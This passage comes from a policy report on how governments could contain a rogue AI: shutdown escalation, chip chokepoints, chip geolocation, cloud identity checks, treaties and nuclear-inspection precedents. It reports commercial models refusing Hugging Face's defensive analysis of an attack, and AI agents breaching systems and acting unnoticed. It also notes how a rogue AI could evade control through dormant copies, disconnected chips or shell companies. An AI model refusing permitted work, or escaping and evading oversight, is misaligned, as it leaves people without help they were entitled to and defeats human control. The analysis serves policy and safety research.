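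*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a plan for shutting down AI systems. If an AI is deliberately resisting people, governments would escalate their response through three levels of severity. At the lowest level, they would watch the AI more closely and isolate particular systems. At the middle level, they would coordinate with other countries to shut down networks and deny it computing power. At the highest level, they would switch off power grids and accept catastrophic harm to their own people to prevent something worse. For failures that no system intends, such as trading agents setting one another off, the plan calls for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets.

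Gruetzemacher also warns governments not to relax these measures until they have eliminated the AI, because it may have left dormant copies on devices elsewhere. He does not say how they would know it was gone. His plan leaves out detection and geopolitics, although he notes that governments would need either to coordinate or to violate one another's sovereignty. The plan therefore does not address the hardest part of removing an AI from a haven. Preventing a return is also the step with the worst record. The Conficker worm was still on nearly a million computers five years after experts had worked out how to remove it.

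Barnett and colleagues rated how ready each technical tool was in July 2025. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, though governments may not be using the tool. The last column adds whether each tool would work if the host refused to help.

| Tool | Readiness | Without the host's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chip shipments | High | Yes, until smugglers take over |
| Inspecting data centres | High | No |
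| Restricting or shutting down a data centre | High | Only by sabotage or force |
| Keeping model weights secure | Medium | Yes, if done before they leak |
| Restricting chip-making equipment and materials | Medium | Yes |
| Location tracking or usage limits built into chips | Low | Possibly, for future chips |
| Monitoring home computers | Low | No |

Most tools available today need someone inside the host country to let inspectors in or cut the power. Those that work from outside mostly affect chips the host has not yet received.

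### Which chokepoints bind an unwilling host?

Chip-making is the strongest chokepoint. Besides TSMC, it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all the fast memory these chips need. A handful of governments could therefore stop supplies to a host that refused to cooperate. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could even halt production of new AI chips worldwide, because the factories are so large, expensive and fragile that rivals could easily check that they had closed.

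But chips already delivered would keep working for years. Meta traced about 220 of the 419 interruptions in its 54-day training run to faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, which is too pessimistic, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site with 6,000 chips and no spares would still have about 3,700 after five years. An embargo would make the site fall behind the rest of the world long before it stopped running.

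A chip could also help the authorities find it. Suppose it holds a secret key and must answer a signed message from a trusted server. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2

kilometres away. An answer within 10 milliseconds places it within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. Servers in many countries could therefore confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is.

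A smuggler can leave the chip disconnected. The authorities would know that it was missing but not where it was, unless the chip was designed to stop working without regular permission. Barnett and colleagues rate such built-in controls as low in readiness, and older chips would lack them.

Checks on cloud customers can stop an AI that rents computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Barnett and colleagues would extend such checks to financial services and freelancing websites, where an AI might earn money. But a shell company or a hired person could pass many of these checks, which also do not apply when an AI's host runs it on its own company's servers.

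Pressure on payments works better against a host state the more legitimate trade it has, which is why it changed Switzerland's behavior but not North Korea's. Issuers of digital coins could freeze some of an AI's holdings without the host's help.

Open-weight models weaken all these controls except those on chips, because a rogue AI built on such a model doesn't need an account that a company could close. If enough governments agreed, they could restrict future releases without new technology.

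Open weights also help defenders. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safety rules blocked the work. The company turned to GLM, an open-weight model from China, which helped it end the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A ban on open-weight models would have left Hugging Face reliant on the companies whose models had blocked its analysis.

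### Treaty proposals

No treaty obliges a government to shut down a rogue AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for one. Most would regulate training runs above a threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. The 10 MW site could reach the lowest threshold in about seven minutes and the highest in 48 days. Some proposals would also reserve larger runs for a joint international laboratory or ban the largest.

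These limits might prevent someone from creating a dangerous AI, but they would do little about one that already exists, because running a trained model does not count as a training run. A treaty against havens would have to cover the data centres where models run, which far outnumber the few sites that can train the most advanced models.

Enforcement is a further weakness. Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause a developer's work if audits found unacceptable risks. A government that had joined the treaty could enforce the order with its own police, but one that had not joined could ignore it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to threaten sabotage,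 which needs no treaty.

In November 2025, the institute's researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to track AI chips and check how their owners used them. They acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist. That July, China had become the first major power to formally propose a world AI organisation. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog compares the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

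### The American and Chinese dialogue

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reported.

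Such a channel could shorten delays like the most avoidable one in the Medicare case, when OpenAI's warning sat in a public mailbox. It would also let either government say early that it was not behind an attack from its territory. But it would not oblige anyone to switch off a server, and either side could stop answering. The war in Ukraine ended US cybersecurity talks with Russia within months of the REvil arrests. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes AI chips, could end this channel too.

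The two governments had already reached one narrow agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give anything up, since each was promising only to do what it presumably intended anyway. Letting each other inspect data centres, by contrast, would reveal both sides' secrets.

### What nuclear inspections have achieved

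The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and the agency's inspectors measure it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Alliances, export controls and the cost of a weapons programme are also part of the reason the number is lower.

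The system has worked worst against governments determined to cheat. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they could see only what Iraq had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice, but countries may refuse to sign it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but they had no power to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

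Chips suit this kind of accounting fairly well, since inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers. Model weights do not, because copying a file leaves the original in place and every count still balances, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less in the store. Nuclear inspectors aim to discover within a month if enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb has gone missing, which would be far too slow for a model file.

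The Proliferation Security Initiative deals with shipments rather than stocks. In December 2002, Spanish sailors boarded a ship flying no flag and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles bound for Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because no law prohibited the sale. In May 2003, President Bush launched the initiative, whose members promise to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related equipment. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, but China and India have not.

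The Proliferation Security Initiative's best-known success came in October 2003, when a German shipowner agreed to divert the *BBC China* to Italy, where officials found parts for enriching uranium on their way to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. American officials have disagreed about whether the initiative deserves the credit, since the tip came from an existing intelligence operation.

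Governments could copy this model for AI chips quickly, because it needs no new treaty. It would still depend on cooperation from each ship's owner or flag state, and it would also need customs officers who can tell a smuggled server from a legal one. Chips are also harder to intercept than missiles, because a smuggler could divide a site's servers among hundreds of ordinary packages.

### Would a few chip-holding states be enough?

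The United States and China together hold about 82% of the world's AI compute. A rogue AI operating at large scale would therefore probably need machines in one of those countries, where the police can shut them down. Any haven elsewhere would depend on chips that a few countries make. Those countries could agree on what not to sell without persuading 193 governments to pass laws, much as seven nuclear suppliers began to do after India's 1974 nuclear test. If a small haven did survive, its hardware would become outdated as the defenders' hardware improved.

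One argument that states could not act together effectively is that a haven would need few chips. The world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100 chips in January 2026, and the 10 MW site needs 6,000, or 0.04% of them. Even if governments perfectly controlled 99% of all chips, the remaining 1% could fill 25 such sites. States that hold chips also can't rely on the AI staying out of their own territory. OpenAI's agents worked inside a company that was paying to monitor them, and the company still took weeks to recognise some of what they had done.

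Both arguments can be right, because they concern different goals. A few states could probably keep a rogue AI from growing into a rival to the rest of the world. They probably couldn't eliminate it, and tens of thousands of agents might do serious harm from a single site.

The case for a small group also assumes that the United States and China act together. If China did nothing, because it suspected that the rogue AI was an American operation or hoped to learn from it, the United States could still order its cloud companies to cut the AI off abroad. But about 28% of the world's AI compute would lie outside American territory, enough for some 700 sites of 10 MW.
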